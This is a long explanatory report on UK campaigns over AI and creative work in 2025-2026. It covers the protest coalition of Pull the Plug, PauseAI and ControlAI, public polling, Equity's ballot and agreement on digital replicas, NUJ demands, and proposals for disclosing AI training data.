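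There was little sign of public demand for an assembly before Pull the Plug appeared. The UK Parliament petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures after six months, far too few for a reply from the government. However, a petition without an organisation to promote it can fail even if many people would agree with it.

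An assembly would be risky for artists. Anyone could answer the government's consultation, but an assembly of 100 people chosen by lot might include only a few who earn their living from creative work. The others would hear from illustrators as well as the start-ups and university researchers who want an exception, and might decide that an opt-out was a fair compromise.

Artists have some reason to expect a sympathetic hearing. Real Media cited a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and benefit to society ahead of economic gains and speed. However, someone who wants fairness may still think that AI should be free to learn from pictures on open websites. A decision in the artists' favour would carry more weight than the consultation because nobody could say that most of the participants came from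 the creative industries.

The discussion after the march was meant to model such an assembly, but its participants had chosen to come because they already objected to AI companies. The marcher who counted the tables wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that each group discussed its concerns and possible remedies, and then one person summarised them for the room. People at one table agreed that users should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. A commenter on the account called it silly to draw an assembly from protesters, because an assembly should represent the whole population. Another replied that such discussions still help people understand the issues and give them a reason to come back.

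### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI campaigns about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Its members fear that companies will build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that this could cause human extinction. Miller, then a doctoral student at Oxford studying the inner workings of language models, told MIT Technology Review that the danger did not depend on a superintelligent machine, because someone might put a much weaker system in charge of nuclear weapons.

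PauseAI's long-term aim is an international treaty that halts frontier development until researchers know how to make it safe. On the march, it asked for a smaller first step, which was for every AI company's chief executive to say publicly that they would support a pause if all the others paused too. Independent auditors would check that each company and country complied. Making the pause conditional is meant to answer the companies' usual objection that a firm that stops alone will lose to its competitors. PauseAI said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed in principle, and wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to follow.

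ControlAI, which did not help organise the march, works mostly in private meetings. It asks MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures to sign a short statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and does not mention copyright or creative work.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to lgonza (2026), a member of a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff had recruited them since December 2024, mainly by writing to politicians they did not know and asking for a meeting. Of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign, roughly half then signed. The figures come largely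 from ControlAI, and lgonza acknowledges a conflict of interest in praising the group.

Some politicians who supported ControlAI did more than sign a statement. On 18 March, the day Liz Kendall announced the government's copyright decision, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, had drafted it with the organisation's help. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, critical infrastructure or national security. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

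John McDonnell, who hosted the freelances' meeting on copyright and jobs in June, was one of its sponsors. He evidently saw no conflict between the two causes, and an MP can support both. But emergency powers over data centres fit a cyber security bill much better than payments to illustrators do.

### Where artists' aims differ from their allies'

In a joint statement two days later, the march's organisers asked the government to back binding citizens' assemblies and stronger safeguards on advanced AI, including a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Neither demand would give artists control over their work unless an assembly later decided to do so.

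For example, two AI systems can both draw a fox even if one developer paid for every picture in its training set and the other paid for none.

| Campaign | If the developer paid for every picture | If the developer paid for none |
|---|---|---|
| Creators' bodies that want licensing | May sell the system | Must get permission for the works or stop using them |
| Pull the Plug | Follows whatever a citizens' assembly decides | Follows whatever a citizens' assembly decides |
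| PauseAI | Must pause if it is building frontier AI | Must pause if it is building frontier AI |
| ControlAI | Faces new rules if the system is among the most powerful | Faces new rules if the system is among the most powerful |

To PauseAI and ControlAI, it makes no difference whether the developer paid artists for their work. An illustrator might let a company train a very powerful general-purpose model on her pictures if it asked first and offered a fair fee, but PauseAI would still want the company to stop. If a small company copied her whole portfolio without asking and used it to build a tool that only draws animals, PauseAI's halt would probably not apply, because nobody expects such a tool to escape human control.

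A pause would also come too late for many artists. It would stop companies from developing more powerful models, but they could presumably keep selling their existing ones, which are already good enough to replace human work on some book covers and translations. A pause might protect people whose work AI can't yet do well, such as some novelists and film-makers. It would also give courts and Parliament time to settle the law on training before the systems improved further.

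Licensing could even give creators a reason to oppose a pause. A publisher that expects a fee for each new training run would lose money if training stopped, and so would an author who gets part of that fee. Few individual creators have received enough from AI companies for this to matter yet, but the conflict would grow if the licensing campaign succeeded.

In its statement, ControlAI praises "specialised AIs", such as those used in science and medicine, for boosting growth and public services. The statement does not mention image and song generators, but these are specialised too, so a politician could sign it and still support a copyright exception for the companies that make them.

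The groups all think voluntary promises by AI companies are inadequate, and most of their proposals would need officials with the power to inspect what the companies are doing. A regulator that could check whether a company was training a dangerous model would be better placed to check what data the company was using, if Parliament gave it that job too.

### Disagreements among the marchers

Fournes told the crowd outside Google DeepMind, "We do not agree on everything", but said they had all concluded that AI companies should slow down. Lurken told Transformer that people did not have to choose between the harm AI does now and less likely but very serious future dangers. Some marchers were unconvinced and had opposite complaints.

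The marcher who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone but was otherwise enthusiastic about the technology, taking job losses seriously but thinking AI would be good for humanity overall. To the marcher, most of the speeches sounded like general left-wing hostility to large technology companies. The marcher did not join the chant of "Stop the slop!", a reference to low-quality AI-generated material, because "slop is not what I'm worried about". The marcher would consider attending another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they disliked.

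Another participant, sayyesdono, wrote in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that there was too much talk of extinction. To sayyesdono, the speakers seemed to be repeating the AI companies' own publicity by presenting AI as immensely powerful. Sayyesdono called this "the worst possible popular front" because it was so far from how most people encounter AI, and also complained that marching past empty offices on a Saturday "felt a bit daft".

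Illustrators' concerns only partly match those of either group. They share sayyesdono's concern with what AI is doing now, but their fear of being replaced assumes that AI is, or will soon be, good at their job. They can agree with PauseAI that the systems are improving quickly, but the cheap, safe AI that a PauseAI supporter might look forward to could put illustrators out of work.

The coalition also has to choose between broad and narrow demands. A general protest against AI can include illustrators, people who live near data centres and parents worried about chatbots, but politicians can act more easily on a precise demand, which also appeals to people who would avoid a general protest. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco in July because it asked only for a conditional pause, and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that a march about "AI BAD"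 would not have had the same appeal. Artists already had several precise demands about AI training, so they had more to lose from a vague common message.

Evans, who wrote the most hostile account of the march, objected to its premise. He recalled predictions in the 1970s that the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain out of work by 1999, and argued that new technology creates more work than it destroys. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects mass unemployment, though past experience can't prove that AI will follow the same pattern. It is less convincing as a reply to illustrators, because total employment can rise while a particular trade collapses, and the new jobs may go to other people. Evans also pointed out that television viewers still prefer a human weather presenter. That may give performers some comfort, but it is less relevant to book illustrators, whom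 most readers never see.

### From social media to Parliament

On 7 June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* presented opposition to AI as a single movement that had begun on social media and was now reaching politicians. Its three main examples were Pull the Plug, ControlAI and Stealing Isn't Innovation, an American campaign against unlicensed training with about 800 signatories. According to the article, the three had no common ideology but were connected by "momentum turning into political pressure".

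The article was right that all three were active and that politicians were taking more interest in AI. It also reported that a clip in which a humanoid robot fires a fake gun at a person had more than 300,000 views, and that a TikTok video about AI-generated sexual images had over 2.2 million likes. Neither video was about copyright, and online audiences of that size did not lead to large protests. Pull the Plug's march had attracted about 300 people three months earlier.

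ControlAI's success is much better evidence for traditional lobbying than for the political power of TikTok. Its staff recruited most of its signatories by contacting politicians directly, starting in December 2024. Supporters on its mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these mostly began in the second half of 2025, when the recruiting was already well under way, and lgonza estimated that they accounted for only about five to ten signatures.

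IBTimes UK reported that ControlAI had support from "more than 100 cross-party UK parliamentarians". A month earlier ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, so the figure was accurate if it included the devolved legislatures. These parliamentarians had signed a statement about superintelligence, but the article gave the figure directly after a section on artists and copyright and treated the campaigns as part of one shared pressure. A reader could easily conclude that the parliamentarians had backed the artists.

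The vote of May 2025, when 272 peers backed Baroness Kidron's clause on disclosure, was a better measure of parliamentary support for artists. The article mentioned neither that vote nor the unions, professional associations and collecting societies that had done most of the lobbying on copyright. The creative industries had defeated an earlier copyright exception before ControlAI's campaign or Pull the Plug existed, so their campaign did not grow out of a recent online backlash.

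The omission was especially noticeable because the London Freelance Branch met in the Commons the next day. McDonnell told a packed room of journalists and photographers that they needed "clarity about what the strategy is" before they left.

IBTimes UK quoted one artist, the illustrator A. Smith, whose view was closer to theirs than to PauseAI's. Smith said that AI was "already out there" and that people now had to manage and regulate it. Smith thought concern about AI needed to move beyond reactions on social media "towards legal protections".

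### How many people are avoiding AI

Kate Devlin of King's College London also spoke at the freelances' meeting. She wrote the report *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026) with Jack Stilgoe of University College London and two colleagues. For the report, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults across the United Kingdom between 12 and 15 June, starting four days after the meeting. The results are relevant to the protesters' hope that they speak for a much larger public.

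The survey asked people whether they deliberately limited their use of AI and why, and whether they could avoid it if they wanted to. It also asked whether they saw more risks or more benefits in it. The main results appeared in July in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026):

- 42 per cent said they deliberately limited how much AI they used.
- The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance, at 29 per cent, followed by a preference for working as they already did, at 22 per cent.
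- 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI.
- 52 per cent saw more risks than benefits, up from 48 per cent in October 2023, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38 to 34 per cent.

"Limiting" AI could mean refusing to use it at all or just keeping bank details out of a chatbot. The 42 per cent included some people who were positive about AI, so the figure does not show how many people opposed AI or boycotted it on behalf of artists. Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* reported that people commonly rejected AI because it did not work as they wanted or because they lacked the skill to instruct it, and less often as a political act. But King's College London said that a lack of skills was not the reason.

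The rise in concern since 2023 was also modest, at four percentage points. Even if the earlier poll was equally large, chance could produce a difference of about three points. Opinion probably became slightly more negative while AI became much more capable and far more widely used.

Young adults were the most likely to limit their use of AI, although they were also more likely than older adults to use it regularly. This suggests that people will not necessarily stop objecting to AI as they become used to it, but their regular use also makes a boycott less likely. One respondent, quoted by Roar News, used AI every day and still wished "it wasn't a thing".

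Public concern about work was stronger. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports a separate King's College London survey of the public, young people, students and employers, carried out in April. Euronews (2026) reported that seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses caused by AI, and more than half expected widespread unemployment. Many people will therefore probably recognise artists' fear of losing work, but they may not support compulsory licences for training, which would not protect their own jobs.

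## Unions bargain over AI at work, December 2025 to summer 2026

The actors' union Equity and the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) both wanted changes to copyright law, but they also tried to get rules on AI into the collective agreements that set pay and conditions in their industries. Unions can bargain directly over practices that compulsory licences for training would not stop, such as a film producer scanning an actor once and using the scan instead of hiring her again.

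Such agreements can help people whom copyright does not. A law requiring the copyright owner's consent to AI training would let a staff reporter's employer decide whether her articles are used. Her union can ask for a say in that decision and in what the newsroom uses AI for. Agreements can also be more detailed than laws usually are, for example by setting the fee for reusing a scan and specifying who may open the file.

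Laura Davison, the NUJ's general secretary, also thought agreements were quicker than legislation. She told the union's meeting in the House of Commons on 8 June 2026 that "they are fast, they are responsive, they are familiar in a way that legislation" is not. Equity's talks with film and television producers were slow, however. By December 2025 they had gone on for 18 months without agreement, according to Particle.news' *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*. The resulting terms were due to start in January 2027, about two and a half years after the talks began. But ministers had been considering copyright and AI since 2024 and had still not changed the law.

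### Equity's ballot on digital scanning

An agreement between Equity and Pact, the trade body for most British production companies, sets the terms for the vast majority of performers' work in film and television. Vibe 107.6 reported that it covers actors, stunt artists, singers and dancers. According to C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote*, the two sides had last negotiated it in 2021. That was before image generators reached the public, and the agreement contained no protections on AI.

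A scan records a performer's face and body so that technicians can build a digital version. "You're ushered into a studio, sometimes a mobile pod," the actor Bertie Carvel told Sky News, as quoted in Stage 101's *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns*. Pact pointed out that scanning had long supported special effects and that most productions did not scan their cast. Performers worried less about the scan than about what a producer might do with the file after filming.

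Equity therefore asked members whether they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure adequate AI protections", as quoted in Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*. The vote was open to members who had worked under the Pact agreement since 2021, of whom there were 7,746 according to Screen Daily. Equity announced on 18 December 2025 that 75.1 per cent of them, or about 5,800 people, had voted, and that 99.6 per cent of those voters had said yes.

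The ballot was indicative, so it tested opinion but had no legal force. IBC explained that refusing a scan while continuing to work counts as industrial action short of a strike, and that a union needs a statutory ballot before it can lawfully call for that. Equity would have risked legal claims from producers if it had called on members to refuse scans without one. A member who refused a scan that her contract required would also have had no special protection.

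Members therefore lost nothing by voting yes, and each had to decide what "adequate" meant. Some might have acted differently with a job at stake. Still, turnout was well above the 50 per cent that the law then required in a statutory ballot, so producers had reason to think Equity could win one. Refusals would have affected only the minority of productions that scan performers, but those probably include many of the expensive ones, where delays cost most.

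### From stalemate to an offer

Two weeks before the result, Rumney (2025) told Pact's members in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* that the negotiations were constructive overall. C21Media described them as a stalemate, with AI a key sticking point. Both descriptions could be true if the two sides were making progress on other subjects.

In January Pact improved its offer on AI. Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the next meeting constructive and agreed to further talks, which would also cover royalties, pay and the auditions that actors film at home. But he said that if the offer was not good enough, "we are prepared to move to a statutory ballot of members", as quoted in BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). The Canary (2026) credited the ballot for the new offer. The timing supports that, since Pact improved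 its offer within about five weeks of the ballot, after 18 months of talks.

Equity then sought help in the United States, sending a delegation to Los Angeles in April. The delegation attended negotiations between the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood studios, and met producers who also use the Pact agreement. SAG-AFTRA's members approved their new contract on 4 June, and The Canary reported that Equity wanted the same rights on AI in Britain. This was a sensible tactic, because a studio that has accepted a safeguard in California will find it harder to argue that it is unworkable in Britain.

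Equity reached a smaller agreement first, with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru (TAC), which represents independent television producers in Wales. Equity's members approved the terms in June, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. The agreement covers programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C and requires producers to get a performer's informed consent before digitally recreating or reusing a performance.

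The main talks produced an offer in November. Creamer (2026) reported in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that almost 8,000 members could vote on it between 16 and 30 November and that the union recommended that they accept it. If they do, the agreement will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

### One scan, two productions

To illustrate the offer, suppose a producer scans an actor who plays a general in a historical series, so the effects team can place her in a battle. A year later, the same company is making a film that needs a general, and it still has her scan.

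Under the 2021 agreement, the outcome would depend largely on the actor's contract. If she had signed a clause giving the producer wide rights over her scan, the producer could probably use it in the film without asking her. A star's agent could have had the clause removed, but an actor with two lines would have found that much harder.

The new contracts would let a producer get permission to use an actor's digital replica only for a specific project, not "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). A company that scanned an actor for a series, for example, would have to ask her again before using the replica in a film. She could then ask what her character does in the film, which she could not have known when she was scanned.

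**Payment.** The producer would have to pay her for using the replica, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing *The Guardian*. How much this protects her depends on the rate. The company has little financial reason to replace her if using the replica costs about as much as hiring her for the equivalent days, but if it costs a tenth as much, she would get only a small fee for work she would otherwise have been hired to do.

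**Access.** Only people with a legitimate business need could have access to the replica. The series' effects artists would qualify, but a colleague who wanted to try out ideas for an advertisement probably would not. This clause supports the ones on permission and payment, which offer little protection once somebody has taken a copy of the file elsewhere.

**Strikes.** The producer could not use her replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". Without this rule, a company could finish a film using digital copies of the striking actors. The ban does not cover uses for which the agreement requires no consent. Producers might want this exception for, say, routine corrections to scenes already shot.

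**Training.** Equity had also asked for informed consent before anyone used performances to train AI systems, but it told members that the offer contained no explicit protection against training without consent. Suppose the producer trains a system on hundreds of hours of recorded battle scenes, and the system generates a general with a new face and voice. The actor would lose the part just as she would to a replica, but the clauses on permission and payment would presumably not apply because nobody has replicated her.

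The offer's biggest weakness is that it leaves the issue of AI training open, so Fleming was generous in calling its terms "the best AI provisions in the business". The ballot may help to explain the result, because performers who refused scans could have denied producers new replicas but could not have taken back existing recordings.

Consent clauses also give less protection to actors who badly need the work. In guidance on its 2023 contract, SAG-AFTRA told American members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who does not agree to a replica. Unless the British agreement forbids this, an unknown actor may have to agree to get the job. Asking for permission for each project still helps after the first job, because an actor can refuse the film without losing the series she has already made.

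The offer seems to exclude the extras who fill a crowd, since Creamer described it as covering featured artists and stunt performers. Yet a crowd is one of the easier things to generate with AI. The agreement would also bind only the producers who use it. If a stranger cloned an actor's voice from online clips, the actor would need a legal remedy, which is one reason Equity (2026) was also calling for a personality right.

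Members had to vote on the whole package. Minimum fees would rise over three years by 24.1 per cent for films with budgets above £50 million, 13.5 per cent for those between £30 million and £50 million, and 9 per cent for television. The initial fee for television work would cover ten years of use instead of 15, so performers in programmes still in use after ten years would receive further payments sooner. An actor who wanted to hold out for a clause on AI training would have had to vote against these pay terms too. A large yes vote would therefore be weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms.

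### What the journalists asked for

The NUJ was at an earlier stage. When its London Freelance Branch met in the Commons on 8 June, the union had no national agreement with publishers on AI to recommend or reject. Its new committee on copyright and AI was about to meet for the first time, and Davison hoped it would collect good practice from workplaces.

Davison summed up the union's principles as consent, control and compensation. Consent covers the use of journalists' work for training, and control covers the use of AI in their workplaces, including who checks its output. Compensation means that technology companies should pay for the journalism they have used, which Davison called "wholesale robbery". She also wanted the companies to disclose their training data and the design of their algorithms.

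The union prefers opt-in consent that a journalist can revoke. If a freelance lets an AI company train on her articles in 2027 and changes her mind in 2028, the company can leave them out of its next training run, but it can't easily remove their influence from a finished model. Revocation would therefore work best as a right to stop further use, and a licence would need to specify whether she keeps the money and how long the company may go on selling the old model. Collective licensing might make this manageable, because one body could tell every licensee that she had withdrawn.

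Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers wanted Parliament to provide "statutory compensation" for creators whose work had gone into AI services based overseas. This would avoid the problem in Getty's case, where British copyright law did not apply to copying done abroad. But somebody would have to decide which creators qualified and how much to pay each of them, and few creators can show which companies used their work.

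Both organisations wanted labels on AI-generated material. Davison said that employers were reluctant to label their journalism on their own, so a regulator should require it across the industry. An editor who labels AI-written articles while rivals do not may make her newspaper look less trustworthy.

The meeting also discussed labelling human work instead. Kate Devlin of King's College London described the Society of Authors' scheme for marking books as human-authored. She said the mark on Sarah Hall's novel *Helm* worked only because readers trusted its publisher, Faber, since anyone could print the same words on a cover. Doran supported such labels for books, but said they would burden a photographer who returns from a war zone with thousands of pictures. She thought AI developers should have to label synthetic images, though she did not expect them to label every frame of a film.

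### A 6 per cent windfall tax

Davison's most specific financial demand was a 6 per cent windfall tax on the largest technology companies to revive the news industry, followed by a continuing digital tax to fund it. The NUJ had taken the idea to a congress of the International Federation of Journalists. Other unions had since been in touch, and Davison hoped to win support in the autumn from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that most British unions belong to.

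A tax has a clear advantage over a copyright claim because the government would not have to prove what a company copied or where. It could also raise money from companies that had moved all their training abroad, if they did enough business in Britain.

The sum would depend on what the government taxed, which Davison did not specify. If a company took £10 billion from British customers and made £1 billion in profit, a 6 per cent tax would raise £600 million if charged on revenue and £60 million if charged on profit. A tax on revenue is harder to avoid by moving profits to another country, but it also falls on loss-making companies, which include some AI developers. The American government would probably object, as it has to Britain's existing tax on digital services.

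The proposed tax is better understood as public funding for news than as compensation, because it would not necessarily pay the people whose work the companies used. John McDonnell, who hosted the meeting, thought it could "absolutely reinvigorate local journalism". That might mean grants to start a newspaper in a town without one, which would create work for reporters but would not pay a freelancer whose old articles are in a training set. If the money went to existing publishers, some of it could reach companies that had already sold their archives to AI developers.

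### Which uses of AI the unions accept

Davison was not asking publishers to give up AI. She described a Birmingham reporter for the newspaper group Reach who uses a translation app to interview residents who do not speak English. She also said that AI had greatly sped up the analysis of large sets of documents, including the Epstein files.

Doran objected to generative AI but not to software that processes or searches for information, and noted that the editing program Photoshop had long contained AI. McDonnell said that unions should want new technology to bring easier work, shorter hours and better pay, and Devlin thought that audiences might accept AI in parts of film-making. Davison did not want a gap to open between journalists who use AI and those who don't, especially among freelances, who have to pay for their own tools and training.

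Employers adopt AI mostly to increase output and cut costs. Sky Sports uses it to cut goals and red cards into short clips for social media, which people then check. By June it had done this for more than 200 games in 2026, with a fraction of the effort once needed, and the clips had attracted 20 million views, according to Davison. Newsquest, another newspaper group, had stopped advertising for "AI-assisted" reporters because it now expected all its reporters to use AI. An authorised replica of a performer can make a film cheaper to produce, as the government's March report acknowledged, and can also earn the performer a fee.

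Whether a use of AI crosses the unions' line can depend on who did the work before. Sky's clips may not have replaced anyone if nobody previously had time to make them, but a broadcaster that used to pay a freelance editor for such clips has replaced that editor. Publishers often say that AI will free reporters to leave the office. Davison was sceptical, because publishers had introduced new technology for decades while the number of reporters fell. Newspapers' shrinking income explains much of that fall, but her argument suggests a sensible clause for an agreement. If a publisher says that AI will save its reporters five hours a week, the union can ask it to put in writing how they will use that time.

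The NUJ had already held a ballot on industrial action at Reach in 2025. Davison said the ballot had particular support at the *Mirror*, where members were very concerned about how the company was introducing AI.

### A second employment rights bill

McDonnell planned to use the law to strengthen this kind of bargaining. He and John Hendy, the Labour peer and employment lawyer, thought the Employment Rights Act 2025 had not gone far enough, and they were preparing to lobby ministers for what McDonnell called an "Employment Rights Bill Mark 2". He said a number of unions supported the idea. The government had not promised such a bill.

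McDonnell wanted the bill to contain three principles on AI. Employers would have to be open about the systems they use and are developing, consult their workers, and assess the effects on employment, including for workers in other countries. Unions would use these principles in their negotiations. If a newspaper group planned to have software write its match reports, for example, it would have to tell the union beforehand and publish an estimate of how many jobs would be lost. As McDonnell described the bill, reporters would have time to organise and could use the estimate in negotiations, but the union could not veto the plan.

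The TUC had proposals for legislation too, and McDonnell asked how the NUJ might refine them. A model bill the TUC published in 2024 dealt mainly with employers' use of AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or dismiss, and would have required employers to consult workers first. This would help a journalist whose employer monitors her output with software, but it would do much less for an illustrator whose client has stopped commissioning work, because nobody has used AI to make a decision about the illustrator as a worker.

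Doran complained that in employment legislation "freelances are always left out of these sorts of things". McDonnell and Hendy's answer was a new legal definition of "worker". British law gives employees the most rights, a middle category of workers fewer, and people in business for themselves very few. A broader definition could cover a freelance journalist who works three shifts a week for one newspaper. It would have to be much broader to cover a photographer who hires assistants, rents a studio and turns over £117,000 a year from many clients.

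The second part of their answer was sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers set minimum terms for a whole industry. If the terms bound every magazine, a publisher could not avoid them by hiring a cheaper or more desperate freelancer.

### Whether freelances can bargain together

Hendy said that the "answer to this is collective bargaining", and that unions should not assume photographers could never have an agreement. Doran's objection, that if one freelance refused a job another would take it, concerns how freelances get an agreement in the first place. Once an agreement exists, a producer who replaces an actor owes the next actor the same minimum terms, and so has less to gain from replacing her.

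The trades with agreements suggest that the number and organisation of the buyers matter more than whether the workers are self-employed.

| Workers | Whom they can bargain with | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Performers in film and television | Pact, for most producers | Offer made in November 2026 |
| Performers in programmes for S4C | TAC, for independent Welsh producers | Terms approved in June 2026 |
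| Journalists at a newspaper group | The publisher | Ballot at Reach in 2025 |
| Commercial photographers and illustrators | A large number of separate clients | No agreement across the trade |

Equity's members are freelances, as Hendy said, but almost all those in film and television deal with companies that one trade body represents. A production also needs its whole cast on particular days, so a few refusals can hold up hundreds of people. S4C's programmes have a single commissioner, and Equity got its terms there first.

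An illustrator might work for a children's publisher in March, a brewery in April and a charity in May, and no organisation can sign an agreement on behalf of all three clients. If she turns down the brewery's job over its contract, the brewery can find someone else online that afternoon without delaying its beer.

Actors also had an advantage because Equity could once keep people without a union card out of much professional acting, which largely solved Doran's problem of others stepping in. Parliament had outlawed that kind of closed shop by the early 1990s. Equity has kept its agreements since then, but photographers would have to build theirs without a closed shop.

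The definition of "worker" also matters because competition law generally forbids independent businesses from agreeing on prices. Staff reporters can demand a minimum rate together, but photographers who run their own companies could break the law by doing the same.

Hendy's case is therefore strongest where a few large clients buy a lot of freelance work. He noted that the NUJ already had agreements for some groups of freelances. For photographers and illustrators, the obvious place to seek one would be with large newspaper and magazine publishers, and an agreement could stop a publisher from demanding AI rights as a condition of a commission. Advertising would be harder, though big agencies might sign something similar. Wedding photography would be impractical to cover because each couple is a separate client.

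Even a good agreement of this kind can set the fee for a photograph without obliging the magazine to commission any. That limit matters more with AI than it did before. Doran was worried about other photographers taking the work, but a magazine can now use an image generator instead of hiring any photographer, and a higher fee makes the generator look cheaper. Photographers would also need the publisher to restrict its use of generated pictures, for example by promising not to put them with news stories. A newspaper that depends on readers' trust might agree to that, but a brewery would have less reason to.

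## April to August 2026: the demand that AI firms disclose their training data

In the spring and summer of 2026, creators' organisations campaigned for a law requiring AI developers to disclose their training data. British law doesn't require this, so a union can negotiate over a publisher's future use of a journalist's articles but can't tell her which AI companies have already copied them. Peers had backed a disclosure duty a year earlier in Baroness Kidron's amendment, but the government put it off in its March report.

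### Why creators want to know

A novelist who suspects that an AI company trained a model on her books has little basis for suing without evidence, and she can't set a price for a use she knows nothing about. A court can order the company to hand over records, but only after she has started a case, and the UK Government accepted that getting information this way can be expensive for both sides. In its impact assessment, the government cited a survey by a collecting society in which only 22 per cent of artists had identified their work in training data.

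Disclosure was also the most widely supported demand. Over 90 per cent of those who answered the question in the government's consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources, and Wiggin noted that no other issue had produced so much agreement. People agreed much less about the details. Technology firms favoured publishing general descriptions voluntarily, while most creators wanted a law requiring enough information to find individual works.

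The government knew of no frontier models being trained in British data centres, so a duty limited to training in Britain would not cover the systems creators complain about most. The Lords committee's version would have covered every model available in Britain.

If a novelist learned from such a disclosure that a company had copied her book in California, she could more easily join an American lawsuit or ask the company to license the book.

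### Lists, crawlers and registers

Developers could disclose their training data in several ways, with very different results for the novelist.

| Form of disclosure | What a novelist could learn | Cost to the developer | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every work | Whether her novel is there, and perhaps which copy | High, if the developer must identify each work and its owner | High, because competitors can see the whole collection |
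| List of web domains and datasets | Whether the developer used a site or collection that might contain her novel | Low | Moderate |
| Crawler identification | Which companies collect material from a website, and why | Low | Low |
| Searchable register | Whether her own novel is there | Moderate or high, because the developer must build and update it | Low, if people can search only for their own works |

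The News Media Association wanted developers to publish lists of works with file names, identifiers and the name of the publisher whose site they had copied. Developers objected that a single web page can contain works by several people, that files often lack reliable labels and that companies don't train on everything they collect. The Startup Coalition said that software could not identify individual works accurately, so staff would have to help. In a collection the size of LAION's, which has 5.85 billion entries, a program that was 99 per cent accurate would leave 58.5 million mistakes for people to find.

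This is a good objection to a rule that makes developers name the owner of every work, but a much weaker one to a rule that makes them publish the records they already have. LAION's list consisted of web addresses and captions, and an illustrator could search such a list for her own portfolio without anyone first identifying her. A company with a folder of e-books could likewise publish the file names. One well-known collection, Books3, consisted of pirated books and formed part of a larger dataset called the Pile.

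Many creators told the government that the cost of disclosure would be low because companies already need to know what they have trained on. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, said that documentation "does not create undue burdens" with the right tools. That is probably true of new training runs, but a company that kept poor records three years ago may struggle to reconstruct what it used.

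The trade-secret objection also has some force, because developers spend money on choosing material and a full list would help their competitors. UKIE, which represents the video games industry, also worried that disclosure could breach confidentiality agreements. Some respondents suspected that companies kept quiet to hide infringement. Both motives are plausible, since the list would be useful to competitors and claimants alike. Even with a full list, the novelist would need to know where the company got her book, because her publisher might have licensed it.

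**Lists of domains and datasets** are cheaper, but the novelist has to do more to find out whether her book was copied. If a developer names a pirate library that holds her novel, she has good reason to think the company copied it. If it names an online bookshop, the company may have collected only the novel's description and a few reviews.

**Crawler identification** helps people who run websites more than people who write books. A newspaper could see which company was collecting its articles and block the crawler or offer a licence. A novelist might learn which companies were crawling her own website, but she wouldn't find out about a pirated copy of her book on someone else's. Most major AI companies already publish information about their crawlers, so the extra cost to them should be small.

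Some consultation respondents proposed a searchable public list of datasets, with details of individual works available on request. They compared this to data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation for the information it holds about them. An American bill would use the courts instead. According to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks TRAIN Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Welch's office, copyright owners would have to swear that they believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work. They could then get a subpoena, a legal order to produce records, but only for material containing their own works.

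If the developer did not comply with the novelist's request, the court would presume that it had copied her work unless it could prove otherwise, which would give developers a strong reason to keep proper records. But she needs some grounds to believe that the developer used her work before she can ask. A public list of domains and datasets could provide them, so the best compromise is probably a short public list combined with detailed answers on request. That would tell her what she needs to know without giving competitors the whole collection.

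An illustrator would need a different kind of search, because her picture of a fox has no standard title and may have a new file name on each site. downthetubes' *New UK petition calls for greater transparency on AI “training data”* described a European Commission study of a possible opt-out registry. The study discussed technology that can recognise content after someone renames or reformats it. A disclosure register could use the same technology to let her search with the picture itself.

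### What the European Union and California require

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training material since August 2025. An official template covers the types and amounts of data, the main public datasets, and the names and purposes of any crawlers. Providers must also state whether they used data from their own customers and how they handled rights reservations. They don't have to list individual works or reveal trade secrets.

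Under the template, larger companies are to name the top 10 per cent of web domains from which they took the most content. A national newspaper would probably be on that list, but the illustrator's portfolio almost certainly would not. The novelist could find out that a company had used a named collection of books and then check whether hers was in it.

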